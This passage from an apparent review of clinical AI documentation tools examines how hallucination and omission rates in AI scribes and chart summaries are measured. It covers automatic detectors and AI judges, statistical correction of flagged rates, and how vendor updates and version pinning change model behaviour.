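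Each experiment covered only 25 notes, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. If five major hallucinations fell at random into two equal sets of notes, a split of four to one or more uneven would occur about three times in eight. The fall in omissions is much harder to explain by chance. But the researchers refined and scored their prompts on the same consultations, so the gains could be smaller on new ones.

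The 1.47% also averages results from very different set-ups. Experiment 5 alone produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. In another experiment the model revised deliberately flawed notes, and in yet another, clinicians wrote the notes. No product had a measured hallucination rate of 1.47%, although later papers often cite the figure as if it described AI scribes in general.

### The comparison with human note-taking

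Everyone who wrote the paper was then employed by Tortus AI, a company that makes note-writing software. The paper discloses this but declares no competing interests. Senior clinicians at the company also made the final decision on each label. This is a good reason to examine the abstract's most commercially useful claim, that the best prompts brought major errors below previously reported human rates. It doesn't show that the counts are wrong, and the transcripts and prompts are public.

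The human figures come from an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, who found about one error and four omissions per human-written note. Asgari and colleagues compare these figures with experiment 8, which had one major hallucination and ten major omissions across 25 notes. The earlier study did not grade errors by their effect on patient safety, so its figures include minor ones. When minor omissions are included, experiment 8 had 3.4 omissions per note and experiment 11 had 2.2. Both are still below the human figure of four, but by much less than the abstract implies, and different people counted the omissions in the two studies.

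Experiment 17 is a fairer test, because the researchers applied their own method to notes that clinicians had written from transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's. This supports the claim that the model and the clinicians were roughly equal, with different weaknesses, but not that the model was better. The comparison is still somewhat artificial, since the clinicians belonged to the company's team and worked from a transcript, while a family doctor normally writes from memory between patients.

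### AI scribes in real and staged visits

*Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compared a scribe's notes with doctors' handwritten notes from 49 real encounters at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa. The scribe worked from raw audio without speaker labels, and no clinician corrected its output. Independent assessors preferred the AI note in 48 encounters and rated the other a tie. The AI notes scored an average of 4.9 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the handwritten notes. The handwritten notes had at least five times the AI notes' rate of moderate-to-severe hallucinations, distortions and omissions.

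This evidence is unusually direct because it concerns real patients and unedited drafts. However, it comes from one hospital, and handwritten notes from a busy clinic are easy to improve on. Such notes may also contain things the doctor saw or already knew, which someone comparing the note with a recording could mistake for hallucinations.

HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports the reverse from a study in the US Veterans Health Administration. Thirty raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers on five standardised primary care cases, and gave the AI notes lower scores. The human note takers were writing up staged cases, probably with more care than a doctor who is running late. Both results make sense if AI scribes write better notes than hurried clinicians but worse notes than careful ones.

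The quality of AI notes is also "quite variable across vendors", according to Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University quoted in The Hospitalist. She led a 2025 study of five AI scribes that found an average of 3.0 errors per case with the potential for moderate-to-severe harm.

Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 AI scribes that the provincial government had approved for purchase. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that all 20 had some problem with accuracy on two simulated conversations. The consultant Will Falk objected that the tests were several years old and that better systems had since appeared (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). That is a fair reason not to judge current products by these results. Two conversations are also too few to estimate any vendor's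 error rate, but they were enough to show that scribes could be approved without producing an accurate note.

Good audits in routine care are still scarce. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Lancet Digital Health* review of 52 scribe studies published between 2023 and 2026. Only four were randomised trials, and few studies formally checked accuracy. The few that did found substantial error rates and recurring omissions. The studies seldom reported room noise or microphone placement, which can both cause transcription errors.

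### Summaries of long records

A tool that summarises charts doesn't need speech recognition, but it has to process far more text. In August 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York posted a preprint on a summary tool built into the Epic record system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the results for 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters at seven hospitals.

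The 12% in the headline is the share of individual facts flagged as hallucinations, not the share of summaries containing one. The researchers built an automatic detector that splits each summary into small units of content and checks them. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units in 671 summaries, or about seven of the roughly 60 units in an average summary.

The number of real errors among those seven depends on the detector's accuracy. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units, taken from only five summaries. That agreement is less impressive than it looks because, if 12% of units were wrong, a detector that flagged nothing would still agree with physicians on 88%. If the detector disagreed with physicians equally often on the remaining summaries, the true error rate could be between about 9% and 15%. Yesil Science's statement that the tool "fabricated" nearly one in eight facts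 is stronger than this evidence supports.

The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, but hospital notes repeat one another heavily, and many have no bearing on the current problem. The low share is a reason to look for omissions, but it doesn't measure how many there were. The tool was also inconsistent. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning.

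In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians were comfortable relying on the output with little verification. Yesil Science interprets this as scepticism, but it could equally indicate too much trust, since a typical summary has about seven flagged units.

In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that long records make errors more likely. They gave BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, 962 questions about real hospital discharge summaries. GPT-4o compared its answers with reference answers that clinicians had verified. BioMistral got 348 wrong, or 36%. Its accuracy was 74.1% when the question came with one discharge summary, 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. In one of the paper's example errors, a model gives pneumonia as the final diagnosis because it was the working diagnosis at admission, although the discharge diagnosis was heart failure.

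The trend with length is more informative than the 36%, because the researchers chose BioMistral for its tendency to hallucinate and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including incomplete ones. When three medical students judged 100 of the answers, their agreement was only modest (a kappa of 0.287), mainly because one of them was much stricter. In a second experiment, the researchers had five small open models criticise and revise their own answers, which improved accuracy significantly in three of them.

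Models also add unsupported material when they summarise clinical-trial records, which are shorter and tidier than hospital charts. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 completed trials for clinicians, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. Williams prompted the models to use only the trial record and to flag missing data.

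One annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six aspects of faithfulness. The lowest average was 1.55, for unsupported claims, followed by 2.29 for the accuracy of numerical results. An average of 1.55 means that between 45% and 73% of the summaries received the lowest score. That is a large share for models explicitly instructed not to add unsupported material, though it rests on one person's judgement.

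Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries automatically and found that giving the models related research abstracts raised the average score by only 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The automatic score had essentially no correlation (−0.06) with the annotator's ratings of unsupported claims, so the increase is not evidence that the abstracts reduced those claims.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

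*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, notes that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of 100 GPT-4 summaries. In a Stanford pilot described by TechTarget, physicians gave feedback on 100 AI summaries during real hospital care and reported hallucinations in 2%.

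| Source | Reported rate | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% | Note sentences that doctors found unsupported |
| TechTarget | 2% | Discharge summaries in which the physicians using them reported a hallucination |
| Yesil Science | 11.79% | Small content units that an automatic detector flagged |
| Liao and colleagues | 36% | Answers that did not match a reference answer |
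| Kornblith | 42% | Emergency summaries with at least one hallucination |

The lowest and highest rates differ largely because one is per sentence and the other per document. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences, so if the errors fell at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. That is close to the 42% for emergency summaries.

Hallucination rates also depend on how each study defines a hallucination. TechTarget and Kornblith use the same unit, yet their rates differ by a factor of 21. The Stanford physicians also reported inaccuracies in 20% of summaries, some of which another study might have called hallucinations. Kornblith found inaccuracies in only 10% of summaries, and hallucinations were more common. Asgari and colleagues counted a reversed negation as a hallucination, while Liao and colleagues' figure includes incomplete answers. *Quality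 of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* separated hallucinations from "accidental inclusions". In that study, physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe had drafted for them in real visits.

How carefully reviewers look for errors probably matters just as much. A physician giving feedback during a shift will miss errors that a reviewer comparing the summary with its source would find. A low error rate can therefore mean that the tool is accurate or that the checking was not thorough. To rank two tools, researchers would have to run both on the same records and have the same reviewers apply one definition.

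Severity is easier to agree on, and the findings are more reassuring. Errors in Kornblith's study had an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7, and only three had the potential for permanent harm or worse. The Stanford physicians judged that 88% of unedited summaries had no potential for harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators later decided it posed no risk.

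### What clinicians catch before signing

All of these rates describe drafts. How many errors reach the record also depends on how many the clinician removes. The best recent evidence on this comes from a randomised trial in a children's emergency department, reported in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). A language model drafted the discharge documents for 58 of the 117 cases analysed.

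Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. They caught 24 of the 44 errors, or 55%. A doctor who was in the room will usually notice a treatment that never happened. A wrong expansion is harder to see because it replaces something that was in the chart. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, and each looks natural in a medical document.

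The researchers found no discrepancy in the final records that they rated as seriously consequential. But with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of records with such a discrepancy could still be as high as about 5%. The trial also took place at a single centre.

By this evidence, the hypothetical warfarin patient's doctor would probably delete the aspirin that the scribe added to her medication list, although 4 in 22 such errors were left in. A physician's experience may affect whether an error is removed. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from it removed the error, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

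The amount of editing is a poor measure of how well clinicians check AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians correct names, doses and test details, but also turn paragraphs into lists and move text between sections. They may therefore edit a draft heavily without correcting its errors, or make few changes because it reads well.

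Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, studied AI-generated and physician-written summaries at NYU Langone Health. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that the pilot covered 100 admissions and that residents, who are doctors in training, edited a smaller share of the AI text. Still, the senior physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes, could explain this pattern, but well-written text also needs fewer style edits.

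Thorough human review can work very well. *For the record*, a narrative review, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after humans checked notes produced by speech recognition. It also cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that pace, a doctor with twenty visits a day would spend an hour and a half editing drafts.

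Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had encountered errors checked more. The survey could not show whether clinicians were sensibly skipping low-risk passages or had become complacent.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because the reviewer has to remember what is missing from the note. Some omissions matter little. The audit of emergency drafts that found the invented splint also found six omissions, but when the same six physicians wrote notes by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time. The 286 major omissions that Asgari and colleagues found were more serious. Each could have changed a diagnosis or a treatment, and a doctor reading only the finished note would have seen nothing wrong.

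## Automatic detectors and AI judges

Clinicians in the children's emergency department trial left 20 of 44 errors in the drafts they edited, and most doctors do not have time to check every note line by line. Software can check thousands of notes overnight, but it misses some false statements and flags some true ones. The share of text it flags is therefore not a hallucination rate until someone has measured both kinds of mistake. Many detectors contain an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's output.

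### Checking a summary claim by claim

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a detector that compares a hospital summary with the patient's own record. One AI-written summary in their paper concerns a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. It contains the sentence "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." (Vasopressors raise blood pressure, and intubation means inserting a breathing tube.) The detector processes it in four steps:

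1. A language model splits the text into short statements that each make one claim. One of them is "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock."
2. The software searches the record for evidence. It has already split the patient's other notes into facts in the same way, and it now retrieves those closest in meaning to the claim. Here it finds nursing notes that give a procedure as the reason for the breathing tube.
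3. An AI judge compares the claim with these facts and labels it Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. For this claim the label is Not Supported, because the record gives a different reason.
4. The software adds up the labels. Of the summary's 30 claims, 27 (90%) were supported, two were not supported and the record did not address one.

The man did have a breathing tube, so only the reason was wrong. A single label for the whole sentence would have hidden that.

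Each step can add errors. In another summary, the splitting step turned a list of normal test results into the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which that test cannot show. In *FactEHR*, a dataset built from 2,168 clinical notes, models differed widely at this step, and Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini. The number of claims is also the denominator of the hallucination rate, so two detectors that find the same errors in a note can report different rates.

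The search step matters most in VeriFact's results. Agreement with clinicians rose as the software retrieved more facts per claim, and was still rising at 50 facts, the most the team's hardware allowed. A true claim looks invented when the search misses the relevant note.

VeriFact also treats the record as true. If the warfarin patient's doctor had signed the note containing the invented aspirin, a later summary that listed aspirin would pass the check. VeriFact checks only the claims in the summary, so it cannot find omissions.

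### Disagreement between repeated answers

A general medical question has no patient record behind it. Some detectors therefore put the same question to the model several times and measure how far the answers differ in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Asked for its target, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D). The software groups answers that mean the same thing and, in the simplest version, calculates

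semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group *c*. If six of ten answers name one variant and four name the other, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten agree, it is 0. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls this method "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". The original paper is more cautious. It covers errors that change arbitrarily from run to run and excludes answers that are consistently wrong because the training data was wrong. Such answers have an entropy of zero, just like consistently correct ones.

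Such errors are common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that when a model hallucinated on a query, its answers all had the same meaning in 39% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset. The 99% came from summaries of financial documents, so the method may also be unreliable on clinical summaries. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) used a stricter criterion and found that a small Llama model gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set.

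The model's token probabilities help identify some of these cases. On six of seven datasets in *From Tokens to Semantics*, they showed more uncertainty for the typical repeated hallucination than for the typical repeated correct answer. Still, 21% to 56% of the repeated hallucinations looked more certain than the typical correct answer. A model that learned a falsehood from planted articles could therefore give the warfarin patient's doctor the same false answer each time she repeated her prompt.

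### CuraView

*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) organises the patient's record as a knowledge graph, a network that links the patient to diagnoses, drugs and test results. For each sentence in a discharge summary, the software retrieves the 20 closest entries and their neighbours. A language model then grades the sentence from E1 (explicitly supported by the record) to E4 (contradicted by it), with E3 meaning that the record offers no support.

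The data came from 250 patients at one Boston hospital. The team used 200 for training and tested the detector on 1,103 sentences from the other 50. Another model had added the errors by rewriting sentences, at a default rate of 40%. It might change aspirin 81 mg to 325 mg or add an operation that never took place.

| Set-up | Errors counted | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned, with graph | Contradictions | 90.9% | 76.5% | 0.831 |
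| Qwen3-14B, not fine-tuned, with graph | Contradictions | 43.0% | 77.9% | 0.554 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned, with graph | All | 83.5% | 81.2% | 0.823 |
| Qwen3-Plus, with graph | All | 83.3% | 54.4% | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-Plus, ordinary text search | All | 83.9% | 51.6% | 0.639 |

The two Qwen3-Plus rows are the closest to a fair test of the graph, which adds only 0.019 there. Fine-tuning made a much larger difference. Ye and colleagues give the graph much of the credit for the gap between the top row (0.831) and the bottom row (0.639), but those rows also differ in the model, its training and the errors counted. A badly built graph can substantially reduce performance, though. F1 rose from 0.553 to 0.791 after the team removed duplicate and fragmented entries.

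The detector was poor at naming the type of error. Even after fine-tuning, its F1 was 0.154 for reversed negations and 0.111 for invented facts. It may still have flagged many of those sentences as errors, but with the wrong label. These two types matter most in practice, as fabrications and negations made up 138 of the 191 hallucinations that doctors found in Asgari and colleagues' notes.

The team also ran CuraView on 25 summaries written by Meditron-7B, a medical model. CuraView flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) and classed 38 of them as invented facts. No physician checked the flags, and CuraView does raise false alarms. In the main test, for example, it flagged a true sentence about intravenous fluids because the treatment had no entry of its own in the procedure records. The true hallucination rate could therefore be well below 29%.

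### Whether detectors find the faulty words

A flag is more useful if it points to the words that are wrong. For *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant one error in each of 300 statements drawn from medical research questions and record its position. They could score 295 of the statements. Each detector divided a statement into units, such as clauses or sentences, and ranked them by how suspicious they looked. It scored a hit if its top-ranked unit overlapped the error.

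Long units are more likely to overlap an error by chance, so the researchers also calculated how often a randomly chosen unit from the same detector would have counted as a hit.

| Detector | Unit | Hits | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, a model trained to mark false passages | Passage | 55.3%* | About 18.8% |
| Check of each clause against the evidence | Clause | 62.0% | 41.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT, disagreement between repeated answers | Sentence | 81.4% | 68.7% |
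| AdaTriple, knowledge graph | Subject–relation–object triple | 39.3% | 36.0% |

*For FAVA, any marked passage that overlapped the error counted.

AdaTriple located errors no better than chance, within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues built it themselves, so they had no obvious motive to understate its performance. In about 41% of the statements, none of the triples it extracted overlapped with the error, so the tool could not have located the error. A doctor in a hurry might check the highlighted words, find them correct and sign a note with the error still in it.

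AdaTriple nevertheless had the second-best average F1 of five detectors (0.609) when the task was only to separate true answers from false ones. The paper concludes that detecting an error and locating it are separate abilities. That seems right, but an F1 of 0.609 is weak evidence that AdaTriple can detect errors. If half the items in a test set are false, a detector that flags every item has an F1 of 0.667, and one of the five detectors scored exactly 0.667 on three of the five datasets.

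This result does not rule out other uses of knowledge graphs. CuraView uses its graph to fetch evidence and then labels whole sentences, so it doesn't depend on extracting a triple that contains the error. Scores for locating errors are hard to compare across studies. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) show that one prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference labels mark characters, words, entities or sentences.

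Real errors may not be confined to specific words. Chen and colleagues also had three language models mark the faulty words in 40 hallucinations that nobody had limited to a single phrase. A human expert reviewed 18 and accepted the marked words in only one. Most of the others reversed a study's entire conclusion, so there was no particular phrase to mark.

### How closely AI judges agree with clinicians

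The three models in that exercise agreed closely with one another (average F1 of 0.87) on passages the expert then rejected, so agreement among AI judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people.

VeriFact was tested more substantially against clinicians' labels. Three clinicians labelled each of about 13,000 statements from the summaries of 100 patients, and the majority label became the reference. On AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched the reference for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims.

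VeriFact appears to agree with the clinicians' majority vote about as often as the average clinician does on sentences, and possibly less often on claims. Chung and colleagues suggest that it exceeds the average clinician, but they compare its agreement with a majority vote to one clinician's agreement with another, and a majority vote is more consistent than any one person's judgment. If every disagreement was two against one, the average clinician matched the majority on about 92% of sentences and 94% of claims. Those figures slightly overstate the clinicians' agreement because each clinician's own vote counted toward the majority.

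The overall percentages also obscure the hard cases, because most claims were supported and easy to confirm. When at least one clinician chose Not Supported, agreement among the three was 34% or lower. A two-to-one split counts as 33%, so they seldom all agreed that a claim was unsupported. Some of this disagreement arose because Not Supported and Not Addressed are hard to tell apart, and VeriFact also separated them differently from the clinicians. On human-written summaries, its agreement with the clinicians was only about 79%, even after the researchers merged those two labels. Doctors include things they learned at the bedside, which VeriFact cannot find in the record. Chung and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall in the same way once a doctor edits an AI draft.

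A judge may be biased towards models from its own family. In VeriFact, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged those claims. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) have since released verdicts from nine judge models, including Gemma and Qwen, in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, so other researchers can look for this bias.

Evidence from elsewhere on family bias is mixed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology exam answers, a Gemma judge scored 0.18 when marking another Gemma model and 0.53 when marking a Qwen model. A Mistral judge, which is related to neither model, showed a similar gap, scoring 0.09 and 0.38, so the Gemma judge's result is not clear evidence of family bias. Something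 about the Gemma model's answers made both judges less accurate.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, found that the judge was stricter on output from its own vendor, though on only 14 items. In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) graded eleven medical imaging models, seven of them from the Qwen family, using a Qwen judge and reference reasoning written by another Qwen model. A Gemini model still ranked first. The direction of a judge's bias is hard to predict, so it is safest to check a sample of each model's output by hand.

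Judges that compare whole answers also tend to prefer longer ones, even when the extra text adds little. Claim-by-claim checking avoids that preference, but adding true, trivial claims to a summary lowers its error rate. A summary with 3 errors in 30 claims has an error rate of 10%, and ten more such claims would lower the rate to 7.5% without removing any of the errors.

### Correcting the observed rate

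The share of claims a detector flags combines real errors with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from epidemiology that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

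Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 8% of claims. The share of claims that are actually false is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. Out of 1,000 claims, 40 are false and the detector flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 correct claims, so 60% of its 80 flags are false alarms.

When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends heavily on specificity. At 92% specificity, false alarms would account for every flag and the corrected rate would be zero, while at 97% it would be 6.5%. A hospital that checked 100 correct claims and found five flagged could not rule out either specificity, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%.

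The denominator is the same quantity that Fiedler used to rate judges. When it is close to zero, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the corrected rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge more carefully, to study whether reviewers of scientific papers raise the same points. The judge correctly identified 61 of 70 matching pairs of comments (87%) and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs (97%). The researchers repeated their correction for the judge's errors 10,000 times on resampled data, so that their confidence intervals included the uncertainty in both rates.

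### Why each setting needs its own labels

That study also applied the two figures to pairs of human-written comments, although its labelled sample contained none. It describes the assumption that the figures still hold there as plausible but untested, and in a hospital such an assumption could easily fail. For example, a detector calibrated on general medicine notes might have the sensitivity and specificity in the example above, but unfamiliar abbreviations in emergency department notes might lower its specificity to 92%. If 4% of claims are false in both departments, the detector would flag 10.9% of the emergency claims, and correcting that figure with the old calibration would give an estimated error rate of 7.8%, almost twice the true rate.

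The same thing can happen when a hospital compares two models. Fiedler found that sharing one calibration between them can reverse their ranking. In the biology test, the corrected scores ranked the more accurate model below the less accurate one with high confidence. An alternative method that uses a human-labelled sample of each model's own answers performed better in simulations but requires more labelling.

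Each hospital therefore needs clinicians to label a random sample of its own claims, including ones the detector did not flag. If clinicians label only the flagged claims, the hospital can calculate precision but will not find the errors the detector missed. It is also better to hide the detector's results from the clinicians, because seeing them can bias their labels.

The clinicians' labels contain mistakes too. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, a judge's measured sensitivity then measures its agreement with the labellers rather than with the truth. Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the labellers err and if the judge doesn't tend to make the same mistakes. Neither condition is easy to meet when clinicians disagree about unsupported claims as much as those in the VeriFact study did.

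### What planted errors do to reported accuracy

Finding real hallucinations takes a lot of work, so researchers often plant errors in known locations. A detector's score on such a test depends partly on how well the planted errors resemble real ones. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) tested this by deleting facts from doctor–patient conversations, so that the summaries contained statements the conversations no longer supported. A detector's performance on these artificial errors did not reliably predict its performance on natural ones. Detectors that used a language model to check individual facts transferred better to natural errors.

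Planted errors can still be useful for training. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes detectors trained only on artificial errors in peer reviews of scientific papers. Their F1 for detecting errors hardly changed when a different model planted the errors, so they had not just learned to recognize one model's errors. The best detector also found all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 real reviews, but it wrongly flagged 22.1% of the rest (about 252), so more than nine in ten of its flags were false.

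Test sets tend to hide this problem because they contain far more errors than real notes do. One human-labelled test set in *MedHal* (2025) has 82 examples with hallucinations and 88 without. If 40% of CuraView's test sentences were false, its scores for all errors imply a specificity of about 87%. In notes like Asgari and colleagues', where 1.47% of sentences were hallucinations, a detector with the same recall and specificity would catch about 12 of the 15 errors in every 1,000 sentences and raise nearly 130 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 81% to about 9%.

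## Changes in behaviour after a vendor updates the model

Every error rate given so far belongs to a particular model on a particular date. Vendors keep changing their products after researchers test them, often without telling customers. Any resulting change in behaviour on a fixed task is vendor-update drift. A doctor who asks the same question once in March and once in May may be unable to tell this drift from run-to-run variation.

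### Variation without an update

An unchanged model's results on individual cases can vary a lot between runs while its average score hardly moves. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* tested ChatGPT-4 five times on the same diagnostic cases. In each run, the right diagnosis was among its first ten suggestions in 69% to 72% of cases. But compared with the first run, the right diagnosis moved up the list in 63 cases, moved down in 56 and stayed in the same place in 82.

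Models show similar variation when they read health records. In *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records*, two models read each report ten times and recorded which conditions the patient had. GPT-4 gave the same result all ten times for 73.6% of the reports, and GPT-3.5 did so for 59.2%. For one patient who had recently quit smoking, GPT-4 recorded chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in five runs and no COPD in the other five. A clinic that ran this report once before an update and once after it could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the update.

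### What a vendor can change

The weights are only one part of the product. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists the parts that a provider can alter after release without changing the model's public name. The clinical effects in this table are hypothetical.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further fine-tuning, or storing the weights at lower precision to save money | A different first-choice drug |
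| System prompt | A new hidden instruction to keep answers short | A missing interaction warning |
| Safety filters | Stricter blocking of questions about overdoses | A refusal in an emergency |
| Routing | Sending questions that look easy to a smaller model | Worse answers to some questions |
| Default settings | Less computing time for reasoning | More errors in complicated cases |
| Search and tools | A new document index | Advice from a different guideline |

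*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the provider of a hosted model can decide when developers move to a new version. With other software components, developers normally make that decision themselves.

A hospital's own changes, such as a new laboratory analyser or report format, can also alter the results. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, advises laboratories to distinguish these changes from the vendor's because the two may need different checks.

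### What pinning a version does and does not fix

Hospital software usually reaches a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), and each request specifies a model by name. Some names, such as "gpt-5", are aliases that refer to whichever version the provider currently recommends. Others, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", identify a snapshot, a single version that should stay the same. Pinning means requesting a snapshot instead of an alias.

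Pinning a model version protects a hospital from having one model swapped for another under the same alias. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented names that customers could pin, and only two published a list of which snapshot each alias pointed to.

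Even when a model's weights are fixed, the system around them can change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found drift in a hosted model that the researchers had pinned, and concludes that pinning the weights does not pin the behaviour. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of trials, while the closest set-up the researchers could later obtain reasoned in all of them. One of their measures halved and a related one did not change, so a single summary score could have hidden the drift.

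*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more dramatic change, though its cause is less certain. Eight runs on a dated GPT-4o snapshot in May 2026 all showed the effect under study, but eight identical runs in June all gave exactly zero. The paper calls an unannounced update the only plausible explanation. That may be right, but eight results of exactly zero could also mean that the researchers' software had stopped reading the model's replies correctly.

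None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests was the one used in the published safety tests. The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so a hospital that tests on one and deploys on the other has not tested the system its doctors use. Doctors who use a public chatbot cannot keep it on a fixed model version, and none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was running.

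The hosting company Replicate labels each model version with a code computed from its contents, so customers can check that the version has not changed. Alternatively, a hospital can run an openly available model on its own computers and control every part of the system, but then it cannot use the strongest commercial models.

### When a vendor retires a version

Hosts eventually retire pinned versions, sometimes on different dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. After retirement, requests for the old version may fail, or the host may redirect them to a newer model, as the hosting company Groq documents for some Llama models.

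Pinning a model version postpones a change and gives the hospital time to test the successor, but in the meantime the pinned model's medical knowledge becomes more out of date. Once the vendor withdraws the old version, nobody can rerun it to investigate a disputed answer or measure how much its answers varied. Any comparison with it then depends on the outputs the hospital saved.

### The prime-number study of 2023

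In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made drift after vendor updates widely known by comparing the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers concluded that the model had lost an ability.

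Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores zero, even if neither can do the arithmetic. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. In most cases, no version did the divisions. One March answer listed all the divisors to check, then stated that the number was prime without checking them.

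Another of the study's tests had a similar flaw. It counted code as a failure if the model had added text that stopped the code from running, without checking whether the code itself was correct. The June version of GPT-4 added such text more often.

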